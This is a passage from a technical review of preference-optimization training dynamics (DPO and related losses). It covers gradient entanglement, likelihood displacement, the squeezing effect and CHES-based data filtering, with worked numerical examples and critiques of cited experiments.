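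Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, combined the two inequalities into one range. If the cosine $\rho$ is positive, the outcome is ideal when

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} .$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both likelihoods fall if the ratio is below the band, and both rise if it is above. The band is $2|\log \rho|$ wide on a logarithmic scale, so it narrows to a point as the gradients become parallel.

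For squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. With $d_l = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, different ratios give these changes:

| $d_w/d_l$ | Change in $y^+$ | Change in $y^-$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The margin shrinks in the last row, so the guarantee that it never shrinks depends on equal weights. With unequal weights, the loss still improves to first order, but it measures something other than the plain margin.

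Because SimPO divides by length, its ratio is $|y^-|/|y^+|$. Longer responses tend to have longer gradients, so when the lengths are very different, this adjustment usually moves the ratio towards the band. Yuan and colleagues therefore expect SimPO to do better than DPO on such data. But nearly identical responses usually have nearly the same length, so their ratio under SimPO is close to 1, as it is under DPO.

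SPPO, another alternative to DPO, pulls $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ towards a large positive number $1/\beta$ and $\log \pi(y^- \mid x)$ towards $-1/\beta$. Its ratio is

$$\frac{d_w}{d_l} = \frac{1/\beta - \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{1/\beta + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)} ,$$

which is above 1. If $1/\beta$ is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −150, the ratio is 1.35. The preferred response then rises more easily than under DPO, and the rejected response falls less easily.

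An SFT term on $y^+$ increases $d_w$ without changing $d_l$, and the increase can be very large. CPO combines an SFT term with a DPO-like loss that has no reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, an SFT weight of 1 and a margin of zero, CPO has $d_l = 0.05$ and $d_w = 1.05$. The ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 21, far above the band in the example, so both responses would become more likely.

### The sentiment experiment

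In the GPT-2 small experiment on sentiment, a longer shared suffix came with a higher cosine between $g^+$ and $g^-$ and a larger fall in the likelihood of $y^+$. Yuan and colleagues took prompts with a clearly positive or negative label from a collection of tweets and made each rejected response by flipping the label. Besides the single-token, short-suffix and long-suffix formats, the preprint of their paper has a fourth, which puts "It has a" before the long-suffix response. A heat map for this format shows the cosine between the gradients of each token in $y^+$ and each token in $y^-$. The value for "positive" against "negative" is below zero, while identical tokens at the same position have much higher values, some close to 1. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the contrasting words prevent entanglement and the identical words cause it.

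The words "It has a" are in the shared prefix, so each word's gradients in the two responses are identical and their cosine in the heat map is exactly 1. Only the shared suffix can show whether identical words in different contexts have similar gradients. Even there, the cosine doesn't measure the size of the gradients, which is small for words that the model predicts with near certainty.

The response-level cosines have a similar weakness. A shared prefix adds the same vector to $g^+$ and $g^-$, which usually raises their cosine but does not change the difference $g^+ - g^-$ or the step. The short-suffix and long-suffix formats have no shared prefix in the preprint, but in the published version Yuan and colleagues describe only three formats, and both suffix formats begin with "It has a". If that description is right, the prefix accounts for part of the positive cosines. It would still not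 explain why a longer suffix gives a higher cosine, since both formats have the same prefix.

### A fall that the condition did not predict

The gradients that Yuan and colleagues measured satisfied the condition for the ideal outcome in both suffix formats, so the first-order calculation failed to predict the fall in $y^+$. This is less surprising given the chart of cosines, whose axis runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. Even at a cosine of 0.4, the rejected gradient would have to be 2.5 times as long as the preferred one before both likelihoods fell. The published version does not mention the failed prediction.

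The formulas follow from calculus and hold for any sufficiently small gradient step on a single pair. Real training differs from this setting in several ways, such as taking large steps.

Training also uses many pairs. If $g_j^+$ and $g_j^-$ are the gradients of pair $j$, and a batch contains several pairs, the preferred response of pair $i$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) \approx \sum_j C_j\,\langle g_i^+,\; g_j^+ - g_j^- \rangle ,$$

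and the condition covers only the term with $j = i$. In the sentiment data, the other terms could easily be large. "Positive sentiment" is the preferred response to a cheerful tweet and the rejected response to a gloomy one, so the gloomy tweets train the model to make the same words less likely. If some of that effect carries over between prompts, it lowers the preferred response for cheerful tweets.

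An experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports this explanation. One gradient step on a single pair raised the likelihood of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, with a negligible effect on unrelated responses. When the step combined many pairs, gradients from one pair affected the likelihoods of semantically related responses in other pairs.

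The optimizer is another possible cause. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the gradient separately for every parameter, so the step is no longer a multiple of $g^+ - g^-$. The plain inner product then does not determine whether a likelihood rises or falls.

The sentiment experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the condition makes, that the likelihood of $y^+$ falls more when the gradients are more similar. It does not show that the fall begins where the inner product exceeds the squared norm, or how much of the fall came from each pair's own gradients.

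### Summaries of Reddit posts

Yuan and colleagues also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, each with two summaries and a label for the better one. They skipped the SFT stage and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For DPO they set $\beta$ to 0.1.

Under DPO, the average log-probabilities of both summaries on held-out data tended to rise in Mistral and fall in Llama-3, while the margin between them grew in both models. The paper's discussion says that both likelihoods tend to fall under DPO, which fits only the Llama-3 run. Yuan and colleagues also saw both likelihoods move together in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, and on UltraFeedback as well as TL;DR. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both can fall in the much smaller Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's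 helpfulness and harmlessness preference pairs.

Other losses changed the pattern roughly as expected from the ratio $d_w/d_l$. SPPO made the preferred summaries more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Each of the four losses with a likelihood term on $y^+$ made the preferred summaries steadily more likely. SimPO lowered the average log-probability per token of both summaries.

The cosines between $g^+$ and $g^-$ were roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for both models and all nine losses. At a cosine of 0.85, both likelihoods move in the same direction if one gradient is at least 18% longer than the other. The high cosines explain why the likelihoods moved together, but whether they rise or fall depends on the gradients' lengths. Yuan and colleagues plot only the cosines for these runs, so the results do not show whether the condition would have predicted a rise in Mistral and a fall in Llama-3.

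Nobody selected these summaries for similar wording, so nearly identical text is not necessary for a high cosine. Without an SFT stage, the model may need the same changes to produce either summary, such as a shift to the short, informal style of a Reddit summary.

These values are also evidence against an assumption in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Its analysis gives each response a single logit and assumes that the gradients of different logits have similar lengths and are almost at right angles. The paper makes this assumption mainly for simplicity and argues that the correlations should be negligible in large enough models. If the assumption held exactly, the cosine between $g^+$ and $g^-$ could not exceed 0.5, and DPO would always raise $y^+$ and lower $y^-$.

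Common words seem to account for some of the similarity between the gradients. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) computed the gradients of $y^+$ and $y^-$ at several checkpoints of a DPO run, with and without the terms for the most frequent tokens, such as "the" and commas. Leaving those terms out lowered the average cosine at every checkpoint. They do not claim that this removes entanglement in general, and a lower cosine alone does not determine whether the likelihood of $y^+$ rises. Dutulescu and colleagues compute the inner product for individual tokens and weaken the penalty on a rejected token whose gradient aligns with that of the preferred response.

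### Normalising the two gradients

The general condition suggests a remedy, which Yuan and colleagues call normalized preference optimization. It divides each gradient by its own length:

$$\Delta\theta = C\left(\frac{g^+}{\|g^+\|} - \frac{g^-}{\|g^-\|}\right) .$$

This sets $d_w/d_l$ to $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, the middle of the disentanglement band on a logarithmic scale. The changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \approx C\,\|g^+\|\,(1 - \rho), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \approx -C\,\|g^-\|\,(1 - \rho) .$$

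The likelihood of the preferred response rises and that of the rejected one falls unless the gradients are parallel. For gradient lengths of 2 and 3 and a cosine $\rho$ of 5/6, the changes are +0.33 and −0.5. Both contain the factor $1 - \rho$, so without a higher learning rate, progress is slow when the gradients are very similar. The method requires the length of each response's gradient, whereas ordinary DPO requires only the weighted difference between the gradients. The preprint gives the update rule but no experiment with it, and the published version drops the proposal.

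Chen and colleagues in effect tested it two years later. Their method, reward calibration, multiplies the weight on $y^+$ by a factor and divides the weight on $y^-$ by the same factor, so that the ratio moves to the middle of the band. To save computation, they estimate the gradient lengths from only the last trainable layer and smooth the estimates over training steps. On Mistral-7B, the band from this layer closely matched the one computed from all trainable parameters.

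The first experiments tracked the band without calibration, on models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. DPO's ratio often lay below the band, and both likelihoods then tended to fall. CPO's ratio moved to the upper edge or above it, and both likelihoods rose. DIL-BCE, a loss with a separate term for each response, mostly stayed inside the band and lowered the likelihood of $y^-$ without lowering that of $y^+$. DDRO also has separate terms but left the band on Pythia-2.8B, so separate terms alone were not enough. Calibration usually brought the ratio back into the band and made the ideal outcome more common.

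This is better evidence for the condition than the sentiment experiment, since the band matched both joint falls and joint rises, but the match is not exact. When Chen and colleagues calibrated CPO on Mistral-7B, both likelihoods fell for short periods although the ratio was largely inside the band. They say the band describes single moments and does not guarantee steady movement over a whole run. Even so, both likelihoods should fall together only at moments when the ratio is outside the band. The ratio may have briefly left the band during those periods. If it did not, interference between pairs or the smoothing of the estimates could explain the discrepancy.

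The benchmark results are harder to interpret. The largest reported gain for DPO is on Mistral-7B, where calibration raised the average score from 24.26 to 36.44 after one pass through the data. After two passes, the scores were 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it. The uncalibrated model's low score after one pass is suspicious. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%, yet it solved 37.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, almost as many as the calibrated model. The uncalibrated DDRO run also has exactly the same scores as this model on ARC and two other benchmarks. A fault in the evaluation seems a more likely explanation than damage from gradient entanglement.

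Elsewhere, calibration affected DPO less. It raised DPO's average by 1.86 points on Pythia-2.8B and by 0.48 points on Qwen2.5-7B, where the standard errors reach 3 points on some benchmarks. It lowered DDRO's average on Pythia-2.8B by 1.35 points. The result was clearer when another language model judged open-ended answers. Pythia-2.8B trained with calibrated DPO won 70.56% of comparisons against the uncalibrated version. With DIL-BCE, whose ratio was already mostly inside the band, the calibrated version won 51.43%.

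## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. If both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and the DPO loss does not control which ones.

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement as training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses $y^+$ in the training set. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as $y^+$, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. For example, when $y^+$ is a refusal, a shift to a different wording of the refusal is benign, but a shift to complying with the request is catastrophic. In mathematics, only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic.

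### From "No" to "Yes"

The destination is easiest to see when each response is a single token, as in the experiments in which models said whether they agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues listed the tokens that gained the most:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens, similar meaning | Gaining tokens, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
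| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

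The variants differ from the original token in capitalisation or in a leading space. Each row gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to tokens that contradict the preferred answer. For example, a model trained to answer "No" instead of "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

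Earlier papers attributed falling likelihoods to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or output tokens, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary for likelihoods to fall. The runs used one prompt and one-token responses, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. Results were similar without SFT and with IPO, a related loss that pulls the margin towards a fixed target. However, training on a single prompt is an extreme setting, so the sizes of these falls are a poor guide to ordinary training.

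### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen with full sentences. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models on pairs of the models' own responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal, and the reward model was used only to rank responses of the same type.

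The only aim of this training was to make the models refuse. It had the opposite effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These are rates on the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate the practical harm of likelihood displacement. In the example it cites, Gemma-2B-IT was asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. It refused before DPO and complied afterwards.

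Discarding the pairs with the most similar hidden embeddings prevented the drop in refusal rates. Refusal rates also did not collapse when the researchers ran DPO on unsafe prompts with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models, and the preferred responses became more likely. The trade-off with helpfulness that is common in safety training is not a good explanation for the drop, because nothing in this data rewarded helpfulness. Mistakes by the reward model are not a good explanation either, since breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

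Razin and colleagues then trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. This is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, because the preferred response already answers an unsafe request. The refusal pairs are closely parallel to "No" and "Never", since both responses refuse and training to separate them moves probability to responses that don't refuse.

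### The geometry of "No", "Never" and "Yes"

This happens because of the tokens' output vectors, which are their rows of the matrix $W$. If training keeps $W$ fixed and moves only the hidden embedding $h$, a DPO step that prefers "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$.

Take a vocabulary of three tokens with two-dimensional output vectors. The first coordinate roughly separates negative answers from positive ones, and "Never" lies further in the negative-answer direction than "No" does. The step is then

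$$(1, 0) - (1.2, 0.5) = (-0.2, -0.5) .$$

Each logit changes by the inner product of the token's vector with this step. Subtracting the probability-weighted average of these changes, −0.189, gives the change in log-probability:

| Token | Output vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.011 |
| Never | (1.2, 0.5) | 0.1 | −0.49 | −0.301 |
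| Yes | (−1, 0) | 0.1 | +0.20 | +0.389 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 0.29, so the loss falls. But the quickest way to move away from "Never" is to move away from negative answers in general, which also slightly lowers the probability of "No". "Yes" lies in the opposite direction and gains all the probability that the other two lose.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for any third token $v$, the change in log-probability is the sum of a term proportional to $W_v \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$ and an amount that is the same for all third tokens. The tokens that gain most are the ones whose output vectors align best with the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. When those two vectors are similar, their difference is small and may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. In the trained models, the difference often had a large component at right angles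 to the preferred token's vector. Output vectors tend to encode meaning in their directions, so this can favour tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings.

The rule is much less informative for longer responses. Whether another response gains probability then also depends on how its hidden embeddings align with those of $y^+$ and $y^-$ at every pair of positions, and the coefficients on these alignments can have either sign. Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to predict which full responses will gain, so they chose tests where good and bad outcomes are easy to tell apart.

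### Why Theorem 1 of Yuan and colleagues predicts a rise

Theorem 1 in the paper by Yuan and colleagues seems to contradict these results. It also concerns two responses of one token each, and it concludes that DPO raises the preferred token and lowers the rejected one. The theorem assumes that the hidden embedding is frozen, that only the output layer $W$ is trainable, and that the model initially spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens. The gradients then satisfy

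$$\langle g^+, g^- \rangle = -\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g^+\|^2 = \|g^-\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2 .$$

Subtracting the inner product from the squared norm shows that a unit step raises the preferred token's log-probability by $\|h\|^2$ and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, whatever the value of $M$.

The first difference from the "No" and "Never" example is which parameters can move. The two assumptions give opposite results for "No" and "Yes", even with the same starting probabilities:

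| Token | Only $h$ trainable | Only $W$ trainable |
|---|---|---|
| No | −0.011 | $+0.3\,\|h\|^2$ |
| Never | −0.301 | $-1.7\,\|h\|^2$ |
| Yes | +0.389 | $-0.7\,\|h\|^2$ |

The similarity between the output vectors has no effect when only $W$ is trainable, but it determines the outcome when only $h$ is.

The uniform start matters less, because although it makes the inner product of the gradients negative, the preferred token's probability rises without it. With a fixed embedding, the formula for the diverging token, $1 - p_{y^+} + p_{y^-}$, applies with an extra factor of $\|h\|^2$, and it is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for training on a single pair. The uniform start does determine where the probability goes. When the preferred and rejected tokens are equally likely, every other token keeps its probability to first order, and the preferred token gains all the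 probability that the rejected token loses. In the table, "No" starts out much more likely than "Never", so "No" also takes probability from "Yes".

If $h$ were the trainable part, "No" would lose probability even under the uniform assumption. With a probability of one third for each token, the log-probability of "No" would fall by 0.037, more than before.

If both $h$ and $W$ are trainable, the two effects add up, and in this small example the output layer's effect is much larger. To produce probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 from these vectors, $h$ has to be about (1.04, −4.57), with a squared length of 22. The output layer then contributes $0.3 \times 22 = 6.6$ to the change for "No", while the movement of $h$ contributes −0.011. The example therefore explains the direction of a moving embedding's effect, but not why that effect would be strong enough to decide the outcome.

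In a real network, many layers produce $h$, and one step changes the weights in all of them. The embedding can therefore move much further than it would as a single vector with the same learning rate. The falls in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B show that this movement can outweigh the output layer's contribution. The output layer's contribution may have been larger in GPT-2 small, where the single-token response became more likely.

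### The squeezing effect

A different explanation involves only the push against $y^-$. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random sentences during DPO runs on ordinary preference data. They found that all of these became less likely, and so asked where the probability had gone.

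Suppose that a step lowers the log-probability of a single token $b$, with no preferred token to raise. From the softmax gradient, the logit of $b$ changes by $-(1 - p_b)$, and the logit of every other token $v$ rises by $p_v$. Tokens that are already likely therefore receive the largest increase. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality for negative updates in reinforcement learning. To first order, the log-probability of each other token changes by

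$$\Delta \log p_v = p_v + p_b - \sum_u p_u^2 .$$

A token gains only if $p_v + p_b$ is larger than the sum of squares. When the model strongly favours one token, the sum is large, and most other tokens lose. The next table shows a unit step for four tokens, first with the least likely one as the rejected token and then with the most likely one:

| Probability before the step | Change in log-probability, rejecting the 0.01 token | Change in log-probability, rejecting the 0.70 token |
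|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.36 |
| 0.09 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| 0.01 | −1.52 | +0.17 |

In the middle column, the most likely token gains about 0.120 in probability. Only 0.015 of that comes from the rejected token. The other 0.105 comes from the two tokens in between, which do not appear in the training example. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If one of the tokens in between is a good answer, it loses probability too. In the last column, the rejected token is the most likely one, and all the others gain probability when it loses some.

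For a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer, Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that of the most likely other token always rises. If the distribution is uniform, all the other tokens gain equally. In their simulation with 50 classes, pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered all the others, including three that had been fairly likely.

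*Gradient-Gated DPO* distinguishes three patterns that can occur together in training. In absolute drift, both responses become less likely while the margin grows. In squeezing, probability concentrates on outputs that were already likely. In valley collapse, the probability of already unlikely outputs falls disproportionately, as it does for the 0.09 token compared with the 0.20 token in the middle column.

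The effect is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. This is common when another model or a person wrote the response, and less common when the model in training produced it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process images and text, and traces it to rejected responses that the model already separates easily. The sigmoid weight reduces the gradients of such pairs, but often not enough. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), likewise attributes squeezing to badly applied gradient ascent, meaning steps that increase the loss on a response to suppress it.

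### Evidence for squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs each from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback. They fed the model each preferred response and recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, while the tracked responses became less likely. For comparison, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose from −130 to −90 during SFT.

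This shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, as expected from squeezing. It is weaker evidence about which tokens gained probability, because the researchers identified the most likely token again at each measurement. That token could have changed during training, whereas the theory predicts gains for the token that was most likely at the start. The most likely tokens at successive positions also need not form a coherent response, since each follows the text of $y^+$ rather than the most likely tokens at earlier positions.

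Two further results fit the explanation. Likelihoods fell faster under DPO after a longer SFT stage, which makes the model's predictions more concentrated. They fell more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less probability, when the researchers included the rejected responses in the SFT stage so that those responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, the Qwen1.5-1.8B model trained this way won about 47% of comparisons with the ordinary version. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The intervention also changed the starting model in other ways, so it is not certain that less squeezing caused the improvement.

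Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot explain likelihood displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland prove that squeezing occurs. In squeezing, the most likely token gets its advantage from the probabilities $p$ in the update. But DPO also pushes $y^+$ up, and if both tokens follow the same context, these probabilities cancel, as they do at any diverging token.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation in their appendix, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts of the two responses are dissimilar. This is plausible for independently written answers, whose contexts have little in common after the first few words. It is less convincing for nearly identical responses, where the squeezing term cancels up to and including the diverging token. In the shared suffix, each rejected token is often the most likely token in its context, and lowering its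 probability spreads probability among the alternatives. Squeezing could still matter after an edit that makes the following text improbable. Otherwise, movement of the hidden embeddings is the better explanation for such pairs.

### Spillover between pairs

Probability can also move because of pairs that belong to other prompts. In the 2025 experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the step that combined many pairs made many of the preferred responses less likely. The paper's theorem on individual responses assumes that each can change independently, in which case a response that wins all its comparisons should become more likely. These decreases therefore suggest that the responses affect one another.

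The paper attributes these interactions partly to similar meanings. After the step on a single pair, a response that resembled $y^+$ in meaning also became noticeably more likely, although it was not in the training data. This result does not rule out other links between pairs, such as shared phrases or a shared style.

Razin and colleagues derive the spillover exactly for single-token responses. Let one pair have the prompt $x$ and the preferred token $y^+$, and let another have the prompt $\tilde{x}$ and the tokens $\tilde{y}^+$ and $\tilde{y}^-$. The second pair changes $\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ in proportion to $\alpha\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde{x}} \rangle$, where

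$$\alpha = [\,y^+ = \tilde{y}^+] - [\,y^+ = \tilde{y}^-] + \pi(\tilde{y}^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}^+ \mid x)$$

and each square bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if not. The inner product was positive for every pair of prompts that they checked in one part of the agreement data, in all three models. A negative $\alpha$ therefore usually means a fall.

Suppose the preferred answer to the first prompt is "No", and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.80, "Yes" 0.15 and "Never" 0.05. The coefficient then depends on the preference in the second pair:

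| Preference in the second pair | $\alpha$ | Effect on "No" for the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No over Yes | +0.35 | Rises |
| Yes over No | −0.35 | Falls |
| Yes over Never | −0.10 | Falls |

In the second row, the prompts conflict directly because one calls for "No" and the other for "Yes". The third row has no conflict, since "No" does not appear in the second pair. Training raises the probability of "Yes" for the second pair's prompt, and some of that increase carries over to the first prompt, where "No" loses probability as a result.

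In this derivation, the spillover passes entirely through the output layer. With only one pair, updates to that layer always push the preferred token's probability up, but with several prompts they can lower the probability of preferred tokens even if all hidden embeddings are fixed. Datasets made by swapping labels, such as the sentiment data, are likely to contain many direct conflicts.

Razin and colleagues also show that training on a second pair tends to move probability towards that pair's preferred token, regardless of the first prompt. The lost probability cannot have mainly gone there in Ren and Sutherland's longer runs, because preferred answers to other training prompts also became less likely.

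## Whether shared text predicts the fall in likelihood

The derivations for single tokens and whole responses show several ways a preferred response can lose probability when the rejected one resembles it. They don't establish whether shared text predicts this loss in ordinary datasets, where pairs also differ in length, quality and source. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* notes that several papers attribute likelihood displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity differently.

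Pal and colleagues supported their 2024 claim about edit distance with evidence from controlled settings. The sentiment experiment by Yuan and colleagues also supports it. In the preprint's three formats without a shared prefix, the raw edit distance is always 1, but the normalised distance is 1 for the single word, 1/2 with the short suffix and 1/6 with the long one. The likelihood of $y^+$ rose only at the largest normalised distance and fell most at the smallest. Normalised edit distance is therefore a good predictor of the change in likelihood when nothing else varies.

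### A score built from hidden embeddings

Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model instead. To first order, $y^+$ becomes less likely when $\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$ is larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. If only the output matrix $W$ is trainable, the gradient for a token $v$ is the product of the vector $e_v - p$ and the hidden embedding $h$. The inner product of two such gradients is then an ordinary product of two numbers:

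$$\langle e_v - p,\; e_u - q \rangle \cdot \langle h, h' \rangle ,$$

where $u$, $q$ and $h'$ are the token, the probabilities and the embedding at the other position. Let $h^+_k$ be the embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of $y^+$, and $h^-_l$ the one for token $l$ of $y^-$. Adding up all pairs of positions gives

$$\langle g^+, g^- \rangle - \|g^+\|^2 = \sum_{k,l} \alpha^-_{kl}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_l \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \alpha^+_{kl}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_l \rangle .$$

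The coefficients $\alpha$ are the first factors in the products and lie between −2 and 2. Across three models and two datasets, an average of over 69% of them were positive. Razin and colleagues then simplify by setting every coefficient to 1. With $H^+ = \sum_k h^+_k$ and $H^- = \sum_l h^-_l$, this leaves the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2 .$$

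A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of $y^+$. Computing the score takes one forward pass for each response and no gradients.

Suppose the embeddings of the preferred response add up to $H^+ = (3, 1)$, which has a squared length of 10. If those of the dispreferred response add up to $H^- = (4, 1)$, the inner product is $12 + 1 = 13$ and the score is $13 - 10 = 3$. If they add up to $H^- = (1, 3)$ instead, the inner product is $3 + 3 = 6$ and the score is $6 - 10 = -4$.

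The score depends on which response is preferred, whereas edit distance is the same in either order. Swapping the labels in the first pair changes the score from 3 to $13 - 17 = -4$. The scores for the two orders add up to $-\|H^+ - H^-\|^2$, so they cannot both be positive.

CHES is not a similarity measure in the everyday sense, because an exact copy of $y^+$ would score 0, which is less than the 3 for $(4, 1)$.

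### Ranking pairs by CHES and by edit distance

To compare the measures, Razin and colleagues took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback and the human-labelled pairs from AlpacaFarm, another set of general instructions. They ranked the pairs by CHES score for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. From each ranking they took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest scores, the highest scores, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model on each subset separately with DPO and recorded the average change in the log-probability of that subset's preferred responses.

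They repeated the procedure with two other rankings. One used normalised edit distance, and the other used the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, which the model computes after reading each complete response.

On UltraFeedback, the CHES ranking perfectly matched the changes in likelihood in every model. Preferred responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring subset and much less likely in the highest-scoring one. The other two rankings predicted almost nothing. In nearly every subset formed from them, preferred responses became more likely on average, and the few falls were small. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

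This is good evidence that edit distance is a poor general predictor on such data, but it covers only the first 16 updates of training, which is one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32. That is a fair test of a first-order theory, but it does not show whether the ranking would hold over longer training, such as the eight epochs in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

### The length of the rejected response

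Length may account for much of CHES's success. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response is often the longer one in pairs with a high score and the shorter one in pairs with a low score. They give examples for Llama-3-8B from the ten highest and ten lowest scores. In the high-scoring example, a word problem about the price of birdhouses, $y^+$ has 210 tokens and $y^-$ has 425. In the low-scoring example, $y^+$ is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and $y^-$ is a 16-token fragment that contains no recipe.

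The reason is that hidden embeddings of current models mostly point in roughly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses are positive. Each extra token in $y^-$ therefore usually adds to the score. In the extreme case where every embedding is the same vector of length 1, the score depends on nothing but the two lengths:

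$$\text{CHES} = |y^+|\,\big(|y^-| - |y^+|\big) .$$

The birdhouse pair would then score about 45,000 and the recipe pair about −250,000, whatever the responses contained.

A long rejected response can itself cause the fall, because its gradient $g^-$ tends to have a large norm, which makes the inner product with $g^+$ larger. But a ranking that mostly reflects length is weak evidence about shared text. The percentile experiment did not include a ranking by difference in length alone, which would have shown how much the embeddings add. Length also affects the measured outcome, because a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens. The same gain per token gives a larger total gain for the long preferred responses in the low-scoring subsets. This cannot explain why the log-probability fell in the high-scoring subsets, but it can exaggerate the difference between subsets.

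Length may also help explain why edit distance predicted the fall in likelihood so poorly. A 508-token response and a 16-token response have a normalised distance of at least 0.97, whichever of them is preferred. Pairs with a long $y^+$ and pairs with a long $y^-$ therefore end up in the same subset, where their effects partly cancel.

For filtering data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version, which replaces each sum with an average:

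$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \frac{\langle H^+, H^- \rangle}{|y^+|\,|y^-|} - \frac{\|H^+\|^2}{|y^+|^2} .$$

Normalisation can change the sign of the score. If the sum $(3, 1)$ comes from two tokens and $(4, 1)$ from four, the averages are $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0.25)$. The raw score is 3, but the normalised score is $1.625 - 2.5 = -0.875$. In the percentile experiment, the raw score produced the perfect ranking, so that result is not direct evidence for the normalised score.

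### Filtering the refusal data

The evidence for the normalised score comes from the refusal experiment, in which DPO on a model's own responses to unsafe prompts made it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores. They compared this with adding an SFT term while training on all the pairs, and with training on the human-labelled responses from other models, which they call "gold" pairs.

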